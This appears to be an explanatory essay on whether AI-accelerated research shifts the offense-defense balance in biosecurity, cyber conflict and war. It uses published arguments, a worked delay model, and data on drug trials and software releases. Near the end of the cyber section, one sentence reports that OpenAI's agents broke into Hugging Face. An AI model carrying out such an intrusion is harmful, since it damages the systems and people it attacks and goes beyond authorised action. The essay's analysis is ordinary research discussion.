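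Bostrom claims only that the evidence doesn't justify confidence that the hypothesis is false. Past survival is weak evidence against it, because if an earlier draw had gone badly, nobody would be around to discuss the question, or only a much diminished society would. But the urn metaphor isn't evidence that a black ball exists either. A technology counts as one only if nobody can put an adequate defense in place under present institutions, and the two sides of this debate disagree about whether anyone could.

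If such a technology exists, Buterin's program of decentralized protection would not be enough. Bostrom argues that a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require very effective preventive policing and global governance. In one of his thought experiments, everyone wears a monitoring device. He acknowledges that these powers could support a tyranny. The choice between the two approaches depends on whether every catastrophic technology has a defense that people can install without controlling what everyone else does.

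### The claim that AI is often offense-dominant

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI is often offense-dominant, meaning that attackers tend to gain more than defenders from a system that can serve both. If this is right, the gains to attackers and defenders would not cancel out even if everyone had the same AI.

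One of their examples is critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Its operators may leave known software flaws unpatched for years because the equipment has to run continuously or the software's maker no longer exists. If an AI system finds such a flaw, an attacker can exploit it immediately, while the operator may be unable to fix it. The strategy therefore calls for restricting access to AI chips and dangerous capabilities, much as governments try to keep weapons materials away from terrorists.

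This conflicts with Saxe's argument that wide access helps defenders because there are more of them. The outcome depends on whether one more attacker with a capable model does more damage than the additional defenders can prevent, rather than on the number of users on each side, and the answer may differ between a modern website and an old power station. *Superintelligence Strategy* supports its claim with examples rather than measurements of what each side would spend, so "often" is a judgment, not an estimate of how frequently offense has the advantage.

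Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. In a 2026 social media post, he warned that forthcoming models could dramatically accelerate research in fields including biology and weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He urged the industry to prioritize safety and security, but thought a good outcome was possible if companies changed course.

### Weapons that could arrive sooner

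*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several weapons that a century of progress in a decade might bring, beginning with engineered pathogens. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a synthetic disease could be worse. They expect faster technological progress to lower the expertise and resources needed to make one.

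MacAskill and Moorhouse also foresee very large swarms of small drones. They calculate that one deadly, autonomous, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, so an attacker might be able to build such a force quickly and in secret. At present, a swarm costs much less to build and operate than to protect against, so the cost ratio behind the offense-defense balance favors the attacker. They say only that drones "may" favor offense as more armies use them, since cheaper defenses could change the ratio.

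An automated industrial economy could produce far more nuclear weapons, even if no one discovered anything new about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even after a full exchange of today's arsenals, but much more likely if the arsenals were orders of magnitude larger.

The most speculative possibility is atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by guiding individual reactive molecules into place. In principle it could make medicines, computer chips and devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but also new weapons, including self-replicating machines with no natural enemies. Living cells already assemble molecules in a similar way, which shows that some form of the technology is possible but not that engineers could build a general version within a decade.

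All of these examples are forecasts, and a list of possible weapons does not show that defenses would lag behind them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, but they write that technology can protect against such risks. For biological threats they recommend germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems that identify and track new pathogens. They worry that people may not put these protections in place soon enough.

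### Threats that outpace countermeasures

GovAI's September 2026 paper makes a more cautious version of the argument. Besides Hinton, its authors include Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. The paper is about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The first risk it describes is that capabilities would grow faster than society could steer or adapt to them.

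The paper measures the returns to research effort by a number r, which must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. One analysis it cites gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

Society would have less time to steer away from dangerous technologies, for example by agreeing not to develop them. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century sped up tenfold. About 200 days would then have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb.

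Society would also have less time to adapt, though GovAI suggests the effect would vary by field. In largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, threats and countermeasures "could both move at the speed of AI systems" and keep pace with each other. This is more hopeful than Hinton's forecast or the infrastructure example in *Superintelligence Strategy*. In other fields, countermeasures depend more than threats on physical work, which AI is less able to speed up. AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but only vaccines need to be manufactured, distributed and given to each person.

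The order of advances could widen the gap between offense and defense. AI models might become capable of dangerous biological work before their developers have adequate safeguards against misuse. It would be much safer for the safeguards to come first, even if both advances arrived just as quickly.

The paper calls all these effects uncertain. The estimates of r rest on limited data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the explosion. AI may become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics, long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation take time. AI could also accelerate safety research and society's response to risks. In fields where defense already has the advantage, further progress could improve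 stability. The paper still argues that severe outcomes are likely enough to justify preparing now, including by developing ways to slow AI research if necessary.

Its own account of how AI learns gives another reason for doubt. AI improves quickly at programming and mathematics because it can make many attempts and immediately find out which ones work. In biology, it may have to depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from real experiments. An attacker designing a new biological weapon would face the same limit, so AI might accelerate that work less than the comparison between viruses and vaccines suggests.

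## The view that faster research does not favor either side

If attackers' and defenders' tools improve at the same rate, neither side should gain an advantage. Advances in rocketry and guidance, for example, improve both missiles and the interceptors that shoot them down. Anyone who thinks AI-accelerated research will favor one side therefore has to explain why it would help that side more.

People who doubt that faster research favors either side make two claims. The historical claim is that past technological revolutions rarely shifted the offense-defense balance, so AI probably won't either. The conceptual claim is that technologies are not inherently offensive or defensive, and that their effect depends on who uses them, where and with what institutions. Someone can accept either claim without the other, since a technology that is not inherently offensive or defensive could still shift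 the balance substantially in a particular field.

### The historical argument

Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues mainly from the records of computer security and war. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, and a terrorist can now carry more computing power than IBM had produced by then. Yet viruses and ransomware don't endanger a large share of the internet economy, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, which Tabarrok considers in line with the growth of the online economy.

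Tabarrok's second record is war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a lot from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. He adds that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable change in biological attacks.

Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because attackers are also defenders. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own systems. If everyone needs both abilities, a technology that makes one easier may not change who wins. He expects AI to change the world as the industrial revolution did, rather than by letting small groups destroy countries. He accepts that AI could be different, but thinks that claiming it is requires a lot of evidence.

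A follow-up essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that defenders adapt, and that the more a new weapon threatens, the more its targets can afford to spend on stopping it. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a US president, so the Secret Service bought armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than losing the carrier.

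This could explain why harm stays roughly stable, but the balance between offense and defense would still have shifted. A navy that spends $100 million to stop $10,000 worth of drones has saved its carrier, but at a much worse cost ratio than before. The argument also works only if a countermeasure exists, the defender can afford it, and it is in place before the attack. The Secret Service is more likely to meet these conditions than a small hospital.

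### Whether the data measure the balance

In a reply to Tabarrok, Ben Stewart objected that two data series are too few to show that technology rarely shifts the balance. Castles favored defenders until cannons could break their walls. Machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage in the First World War, and tanks later helped attackers. Stewart also considered war deaths a poor measure of the balance, because many other things affect them.

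A reader of *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that deaths peaked in the First World War, even though defense had a well-known advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* offers one explanation, based on a formal model. In the model, wars are likely when offense has a large advantage, but they tend to be smaller, shorter and less destructive. An intermediate advantage is worst, because states have to arm heavily to deter each other, and the wars that do break out are longer and more destructive. The balance could therefore swing widely without producing a trend in deaths.

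The global average also hides losses in particular countries. A comment on *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* cites the English Civil War, which killed about 4.5 percent of the population but hardly affected the worldwide death rate. A temporary advantage can also destroy a society. Another of Tabarrok's readers said better logistics gave the Mongols a lead of about 60 years. A later return to equilibrium did not help the people they conquered.

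Computer security has a similar problem, because people put valuable things online only if they expect to be able to protect them. In the Second World War, governments assembled teams of brilliant people who often broke other governments' codes. Today anyone can download free encryption software that governments probably can't break directly, although they may find a way around it. The LessWrong readers who gave this example consider it a massive shift toward defense. Without such software, the internet economy would be much smaller, but the share of it lost to hackers might be about the same.

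Stewart agrees with Tabarrok that shifts in the balance don't strongly affect how often or how intensely states fight. He is more worried about small groups with cheap weapons, such as improvised explosives, that are very expensive to defend against. Tabarrok's explanation for the stability doesn't cover these groups. Wei Dai, who also replied, noted that a person who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. David Manheim concluded that if Tabarrok has explained the past correctly, people should worry more about AI and biology. Manheim's reply weakens the historical argument more than the missing examples do, because he accepts the data and the explanation but still rejects the forecast.

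### Why a stable average may not be reassuring

Even a perfect record of war deaths would say little about the worst wars, because they are so rare. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, examined this problem with data on the last 2,000 years. In the kind of distribution they used, the chance that a war kills more than x people falls, for large x, roughly as

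P(deaths > x) ∝ x^(−α)

If α is 1, a war at least ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely, so each tenfold step in size adds the same amount to the expected number of deaths. If α is below 1, the larger wars add more than the smaller ones, and the expected number has no upper limit. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that estimates of α for war are often below 1.

A war can't kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb built that limit into their method. Their estimate of the true average death toll was then finite, but still considerably larger than the average for recorded wars. They also found no trend in the time between very large wars. Their work therefore supports Tabarrok's claim that war has no clear trend, but the higher average is a strong reason not to take comfort from it.

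The record is also short for the most dangerous weapons. If nuclear weapons had created a 1 percent chance each year of a war that ended civilization, the chance of no such war between 1945 and 2013 would be 0.99^68, or about 50 percent, so survival until 2013 can't rule out a risk of that size. The writer Gwern replied to Tabarrok that designers have thought of far more destructive nuclear weapons, which no state has built because normal governments have no use for them. The absence of these weapons from the record doesn't show that they are impossible, and only a few governments have ever been able to consider building them.

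The historical claim is therefore a good reason to doubt confident predictions that AI will permanently upset the balance between offense and defense in ordinary warfare or cybercrime. It is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, especially those that small groups could cause, because a temporary advantage for defense can't make up for an attack from which nobody recovers.

### Technologies with no fixed side

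The conceptual claim doesn't need a stable past. Corsi and colleagues argue that whether an AI system mainly threatens or protects society depends on six factors:

- what it can do, both how many fields it covers and how deeply;
- who can use it, and how closely they can direct it;
- how easily people can modify it or transfer its abilities to other models;
- how its developer releases it, and how easily it fits into other products;
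- its technical safeguards, and the monitoring of its use;
- the political situation and the strength of regulation.

They apply the list to disinformation. A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that even professionals find convincing, but it can also help spot subtle errors in such advice. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and defenders can retrain it to recognize new kinds of false content. A developer that offers the model only through its own service can watch for misuse, but this somewhat limits legitimate users who need more freedom. The same model is likely to do more damage before an election in an unstable country than in a place where regulators are strong and platforms have to label AI-generated content.

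Corsi and colleagues single out access as a useful place to intervene, since even a very capable system does limited harm or good if few people can use it. But they concede that offense often has natural advantages, so a dual-use technology may not benefit both sides equally. They haven't yet given the factors numerical weights, so an analyst can use the list to decide what to examine but not to make a forecast.

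### Eighteen arguments about cyber conflict

For cyber conflict, Lohn collected the main arguments from earlier research and found nine for each side. The rows below don't pair them.

| Arguments for a defensive advantage | Arguments for an offensive advantage |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems that attackers must enter | Attackers need only one success |
| Defenders can limit damage and recover | Attackers choose whom to strike |
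| Defenders can observe their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can install powerful computers on site | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every layer of defense | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defense has to be reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defense involves more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | Defense has systematic vulnerabilities |
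| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defense has systemic vulnerabilities |

The equal count doesn't show which side is ahead, because Lohn doesn't weigh the arguments against each other. He asks how AI would strengthen or weaken each one, and the answer often depends on the details. A defender can run a large AI model on its own computers to search a gigabyte of software for flaws. An intruder inside the same network can't easily do that, because running a large model there or sending the data out could reveal the attack. But the defender loses this advantage if the software is open source, because attackers can search a copy on their own computers.

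Speed can also help either side. AI that detects intruders sooner strengthens layered defenses, but AI that shortens the preparation of an attack from months to days gives defenders less warning. Lohn expects expert-level AI to help small organizations especially, because they can't afford top security staff and have fewer systems to protect. They could become harder targets than large companies, depending partly on who gets that AI and how many ways to break in remain undiscovered.

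*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, similarly concludes that the net advantage from AI in cyber conflict is "not predetermined", differs between tools, and depends on choices about research and deployment. Withers thinks AI has so far tended to help defenders, because it lets them watch large networks and respond at the speed of automated attacks.

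He describes three developments that could reverse this, beginning with the cost of running AI. Older automated security tools cost almost nothing to run, so a defender could use them everywhere. The most capable AI models do better when they run for longer, but longer runs cost more. Suppose a thorough search costs $1,000 per system. A company with 10,000 systems would pay $10 million to check them all, while an attacker could try 50 of them for $50,000. The price of a given level of ability is falling fast, so the problem mostly concerns the newest models and attackers who can afford them.

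AI could also automate whole attacks, from choosing a target to doing the damage. Sophisticated attacks have so far needed months of preparation, which Withers thinks helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. AI may also remain unreliable, which attackers tolerate more easily than defenders do. Withers gives these dangers more space than the benefits because they would matter more if they came true, not necessarily because the evidence for them is stronger. In September 2025 he still called a fully autonomous AI hacker speculative. Ten months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which makes that danger look much closer.

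### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Some scholars of international relations doubt that the offense-defense balance is a useful concept. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether technology, geography and human factors combine into a meaningful balance that substantially affects the likelihood and severity of war. Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes offense-defense theory as a collection of hypotheses about the balance's effects, although its supporters value its contributions.

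People disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage even when wars are well documented. One reader of *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* cited a military historian's view that fixed defenses can no longer hold in wars between rich, high-tech armies. Another replied that the war in Ukraine had made this view much less plausible, because prepared defenders there have usually had a strong advantage.

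The best reply to the critics is to apply Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio only to a particular attack on a particular defender with a known budget. Withers likewise defines the offense-defense balance for a pair of opponents with particular goals and technologies.

As The Course Correct points out, however, two rivals have two offense-defense balances, because either could attack. Suppose state A has to spend $2 on an attack for every $1 that B spends on defense, while B has to spend only $1 on an attack for every $5 that A spends on defense. The ratios of attack spending to defense spending are 2 and 0.2. A is at a disadvantage when it attacks but at a greater one when it defends, so attacking is the better use of its money. B also has a larger advantage in attack than in defense. When the product of the two ratios is below 1, as it is here (0.4), both states do comparatively better by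 attacking. If A built fortifications that raised the second ratio to 1, the product would rise to 2, and both would do comparatively better by defending. The same fortifications might be useless against a third state.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes experiments in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems in live competitions. When the researchers counted a defense as successful only if it also kept the services running, they found no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers' rate of getting in. This is evidence against an inevitable advantage for offense, but it doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. Competitions also leave out much of what slows real defenders, such as being unable to switch off hospital equipment to install a fix.

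### Answers for each field

If the balance depends on the attack and the defender, there is no reason to expect the same answer for software, biology and war. Withers thinks AI has so far tended to help defenders in cyber conflict, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

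The overall effect depends on how much harm is at stake in each field, as well as on how many fields favor each side. Defense could gain in nine fields out of ten, including spam filtering, and people could still be less safe if faster research in the tenth made it easier to cause a pandemic. The effect in each field depends on which parts of the attacker's and the defender's work AI would speed up, which parts would stay slow, and how much harm an attack could do in the meantime.

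## When research speeds up but testing and deployment do not

If AI speeds up research but leaves other work at its old pace, the outcome depends more on the slow work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this "asymmetric acceleration" and compares it to slowing down every process that doesn't speed up. Both defenders and attackers can have slow work left after the research ends, and the side with less of it gains more from faster research.

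### A model of delay

The following model is an invented illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Each side's capability arrives after

T = R/k + P

years. R is how long the research would take at today's speed, and k is how many times faster AI makes it. P is the time for everything after the research: deployment for the defender, and testing, building and delivering a weapon for the attacker. In the model, AI does not shorten P.

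If the defender is ready later than the attacker, the difference is the exposure window. With D for defense and O for offense, it lasts

W = (R_D − R_O)/k + (P_D − P_O)

years, and a negative result means that the defense comes first. The earlier example of a vaccine that takes two years to deploy fits this formula, with R = 10 and P = 2 for the defender and R = 11 and P = 0 for the attacker.

Faster research can open or close a window in which offense is ready before defense. Suppose both sides start at the same time and their research speeds up equally. In case A, offense needs 10 years of research and 1 year of other work, while defense needs 8 years of research and 3 of other work. Both would take 11 years at the original pace, so any speedup in research makes offense ready first. In case B, offense needs 6 years of research and 2 of other work, while defense needs 12 years of research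 and 1 of other work. Offense would be ready 5 years before defense at the original pace, but a sixfold speedup in research would close that gap.

| Speed-up k | Case A: offense ready | Case A: defense ready | Case A: window | Case B: offense ready | Case B: defense ready | Case B: window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 11 | Year 11 | None | Year 8 | Year 13 | 5 years |
| 2 | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 year | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 years |
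| 5 | Year 3 | Year 4.6 | 1.6 years | Year 3.2 | Year 3.4 | 0.2 years |
| 10 | Year 2 | Year 3.8 | 1.8 years | Year 2.6 | Year 2.2 | None |

In case A, at today's research speed, the defender's shorter research exactly makes up for its longer deployment. Acceleration shrinks the research advantage but not the deployment disadvantage, so a window of 1.8 years opens even though protection arrives seven years sooner. In case B, the defender is held back by slow research, which AI speeds up, and the five-year window closes once research is six times as fast. For very large k, R/k approaches zero, and the order depends only on the two values of P.

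If both sides need the same research, such as finding the same flaw in a program, the window lasts P_D − P_O however fast the research goes. Faster research makes these windows more frequent but does not change their length.

A defender with more computing power might have a larger k than the attacker, but in case A this would not be enough. An attacker with k = 10 is ready in year 2, while a defender whose research took no time would still not be ready until year 3. The greater resources of lawful organizations can therefore fail to protect people if those resources go only into research and not into trial sites, factories and installation.

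### Defenses that start after the threat appears

The calculation so far assumes that both sides start at the same time, but defenders often don't know what to defend against until the threat exists. The window then lasts as long as the defender takes to research, test and deploy a defense, which is R/k + P. With R = 5 and P = 1, it falls from 6 years at today's research speed to 1.5 years when research is ten times as fast, and it can't fall below 1 year however fast research becomes.

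But faster research may also produce threats more often. Suppose a new threats appear each year at today's speed, and ak when research is k times as fast. The average number of threats without a defense at any one time is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long each stays open:

N = ak(R/k + P) = a(R + kP)

If one new threat appears per decade at today's research speed (a = 0.1), the average number of undefended threats at any time is 0.6, rising to 1.5 when research is ten times faster. If threats appear at random, people would face at least one undefended threat 45 percent of the time today and 78 percent of the time after the speed-up. The whole increase comes from P, the time taken by testing and deployment, because if P were zero, faster responses would exactly cancel out the more frequent threats.

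The result looks better counted per threat than per year. At today's speed, ten threats would appear over a century and stay open for 6 years each, for a total of 60 years of exposure. At ten times the speed, the same ten would appear within a decade and stay open for 1.5 years each, for a total of 15 years. The total is the better measure if the world eventually runs out of new threats, but if research keeps finding them at the faster rate, the higher yearly exposure continues.

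Both calculations assume that defenders can deploy any number of defenses at once. If the same regulators and factories could handle only one defense a year, they would have plenty of spare time with one threat per decade but none with one threat a year. At the faster rate, whenever two threats came close together, the backlog would be hard to clear.

Defenders also finish deployment at different times. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a formal model of giving new AI systems to selected defenders first, treats deployment time as random and counts a defender as protected only when deployment is complete. It uses an exponential distribution, so a defender who needs a year on average has a 39 percent chance of finishing within six months and a 14 percent chance of still being unprotected after two years. An attacker who can choose among many targets will look for defenders who haven't finished.

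### How long it takes to test a medicine

Medicine has the best records of how long testing and approval take. Phase 1 trials check a drug's safety and dose in a few dozen people, phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials compare it with the alternatives in hundreds or thousands of patients. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports, using data from 2011 to 2020, that successful drugs took about 10.5 years to go from phase 1 to approval: 2.3 years in phase 1, 3.6 in phase 2, 3.3 in phase 3 and 1.3 in regulatory review. The review also includes another estimate, with a median of 8.3 years.

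Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that developing a drug, including discovery, takes up to 15 years. If about 4.5 of those years come before human trials, making that part ten times as fast would only shorten the total from 15 years to about 11.

Some of the waiting is unavoidable. A trial that measures whether patients live two years longer can't finish in less than two years. Regulators can instead accept an earlier sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and drugs with this kind of accelerated approval finish clinical development about three years sooner. Giving a project priority can also shorten the wait. The first Covid-19 vaccines went through human trials in less than a year, so the ten-year figure is a guide to ordinary medicine and not a minimum for emergencies.

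Trials cause delay, but they also screen out bad drugs. About 90 percent of drugs fail during testing, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026). A defender who skipped the trials could distribute drugs sooner, but most of them wouldn't work or wouldn't be safe.

AI might shorten P indirectly by designing drugs that fail less often. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that molecules discovered with AI pass phase 1 almost 90 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 65 percent historically. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, they pass about 40 percent of the time, no better than usual. The phase 1 advantage may also come from choosing well-understood diseases and familiar chemistry rather than from better design.

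AI could also supply more candidates to test in parallel. If each has a 10 percent chance of success, independent of the others, 22 candidates give a 90 percent chance that at least one works. This makes success more likely but does not shorten any trial, and it requires enough patients for 22 trials.

Money and computing power have not so far removed the wait for testing and approval. Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug discovery company, has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a human trial, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, though a decision on one candidate is due in early 2027 and people disagree about which drugs count as AI drugs.

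### What has shortened trials and approval

Companies that use AI to run trials report modest time savings. Applied Clinical Trials describes 36 cases in which AI reduced the time for a task by 18 percent on average, even after counting the time people spent checking its work. The largest savings came from writing applications to regulators. The companies supplied these figures themselves, and a company whose AI project failed has little reason to report it.

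Finding suitable patients is another slow step. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), clinicians reviewed each of 100 cases both with and without help from a system called TrialGPT 2.0, and decided faster with it. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) describes a Tufts University analysis that suggests AI tools could take months off cancer trials. But the Tufts researchers worked with Medable, which sells such tools and supplied the data, according to pharmaphorum's *Medable, Tufts CSDD value AI gain at $21m net per programme*.

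In case A, an 18 percent cut in the defender's P would shorten the window at k = 10 from 1.8 years to about 1.3. Closing the window would take a 60 percent cut. Industry-wide data don't show a cut close to that size. IQVIA (2026), a company that collects data on drug development, found that development times grew longer in 2025 and matched the longest of the past decade. Many of those projects began before today's AI tools existed, so newer projects could still be saving time.

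Changes in the rules may save more time. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced two trials, one run by AstraZeneca and the other by Amgen, that send it selected results as they come in. Companies normally finish a phase, analyze the data and submit them before the next phase begins, and the agency hopes to remove most of the pause between phases. Its chief AI officer said the change could save "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). The FDA has shown that it can receive the data but has not yet measured any time saved.

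Approval itself can be quick. In August 2026 the FDA approved the cancer drug daraxonrasib 40 days after its maker applied, under a priority program that BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026) describes. If every drug were approved as quickly, the average time to approval would fall only from 10.5 years to about 9.3, because trials take most of that time. BioSpace reports that the program may be ending.

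*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that faster AI progress could leave institutions less prepared but could also prompt governments to reform. P depends partly on political choices, which may change when people are frightened.

### Factories and doses

An approved vaccine still has to be made in quantity. For example, if factories could fill 500 million doses a month, making one dose for each of 8 billion people would take 16 months. Designing the vaccine a year sooner would let production start earlier, but it would still take 16 months. Governments can save time by paying for factories before the trials end, at the risk of wasting the money if the vaccine fails.

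MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up production eventually. They think robots that can do most skilled physical work would build more factories and robots, and that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. The change would begin gradually because people would have to help build the first of these robots. If research speeds up first, there could be years in which designs appear much faster than anyone can manufacture them. Faster factories would also shorten the attacker's P.

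### From written code to used software

In one study, AI tools increased coding activity much more than software releases, even though software needs no clinical trials or factories. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Commits, which are saved sets of code changes, rose by as much as 180 percent, while the number of projects rose by 50 percent and the number of software releases by 30 percent.

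The gains shrink at almost every stage between writing code and releasing it. The table shows separate effects for code-completion tools and for agents that write code alongside the developer.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Changes proposed for review | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
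| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The explanation in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* is that each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and that neither can easily replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when two inputs mostly have to be used together. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. In the standard form of such a model, if the previous stage produces x times as much while human effort stays the same, their estimates imply that the next stage produces

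y = (0.75·x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. Doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 43 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by no more than 59 percent. If AI only wrote code and people did everything afterward, unlimited code would lead to about 9 percent more releases.

Agents did better than this because they also take over some of the later work, such as submitting finished changes for review. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the gap between writing and releasing code may narrow. They call the model highly stylized, and their data leave out software that companies build for internal use.

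Developers might also adopt AI tools just when they are about to write more code anyway. To check, the researchers looked at two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23 percent. Agents raised them by 109 percent, so the large increase in coding is probably real.

Release counts suggest that human review limits how much faster software reaches users, though they don't show how long a finished fix waits in a queue. METR found a similar gap at Anthropic between the productivity staff reported and the company's progress.

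Releasing more software also doesn't guarantee that people will use more of it. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The apps may be worse, or people may be slow to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Similarly, a security fix doesn't protect users who haven't installed it.

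An attacker who writes a program for a single break-in doesn't need a reviewer to approve it or customers to adopt it. More of the 180 percent increase in coding could therefore become usable attacks than usable defenses, but nobody has measured this.

### Attackers have to wait too

Attacks can have several stages too, and AI agents did not reliably complete such attacks within the 15-minute limit in the live competitions described in *Cybersecurity AI*. Defending agents often found and blocked the weak point sooner, though they sometimes interrupted the service they were protecting. The paper recommends adding realistic obstacles to future competitions, such as requiring fixes to pass through several steps before installation. This would show how much of their speed defenders would keep outside a competition.

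Physical weapons can have a very long P. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested the first atomic bomb six and a half years later, after building industrial plants to produce the fissile material. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the same events happening ten times faster, which would require construction to speed up as much as physics. If three of those years had been construction that nobody could speed up, research at ten times the speed would have produced the bomb after about 3.4 years.

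Small groups would face shorter delays if they could use equipment already on sale, and a software attacker may face almost none once the program works. A defender facing that attacker is probably in case A. A defender who can update existing equipment faster than an enemy can build new weapons is closer to case B.

The attacker's P is much harder to measure than the defender's. Drug companies and software projects publish their start and finish dates, but attackers usually keep their preparations secret, and those who give up may never be noticed. Estimates of how long an attack takes to prepare therefore come mostly from attacks that succeeded or were caught.

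## Whether more effort exhausts the ways to attack

Cheap AI labor could let attackers and defenders do much more work, as well as finish it sooner. If a system has a limited number of weak points, defenders who do enough work may eventually cover them all, leaving attackers nothing to find. But the extra work may not make defenders any safer if new weak points keep appearing.

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In its models of ground invasions and software flaws, extra investment favors attackers at first and defenders later. The paper calls this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

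### Why the same ratio can give different results

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the offense-defense balance often changes as both sides invest more. Writers often treat it as a fixed ratio, so that an attacker who needs $3 million against $1 million of defense would need $6 million against $2 million. But a wall along half a border does little good because invaders can go around it, so a state that doubles its spending and finishes the wall gets much more than twice the protection. France left its border with Belgium outside the Maginot Line partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have done notably better.

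Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore describe an attack's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's investment, D. To see how the balance between offense and defense changes as investment grows, they increase A and D while keeping their ratio constant.

Technology can also create new forms of conflict or change how existing ones work, which the scaling analysis doesn't cover. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a summary for general readers, Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that these changes are harder to forecast than growth in quantity. Before the First World War, for example, most analysts failed to recognize how much machine guns would help defenders.

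### Armies along a border

The invasion model divides a front into N points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force D evenly. The attacker masses its force A at as few points as it can, up to a density M at which troops get in each other's way. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than B times as many troops there as the defender has. The expected size of the force that gets through is

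E[S] = Σ max(0, aᵢ − B · min(M, D/N))

where aᵢ is the attacker's force at point i and the sum runs over all N points. A military rule of thumb puts B at 3. The table uses the values from Garfinkel and Dafoe's own example (N = 10, B = 2, M = 1) and gives both sides equal forces.

| Size of each side's force | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

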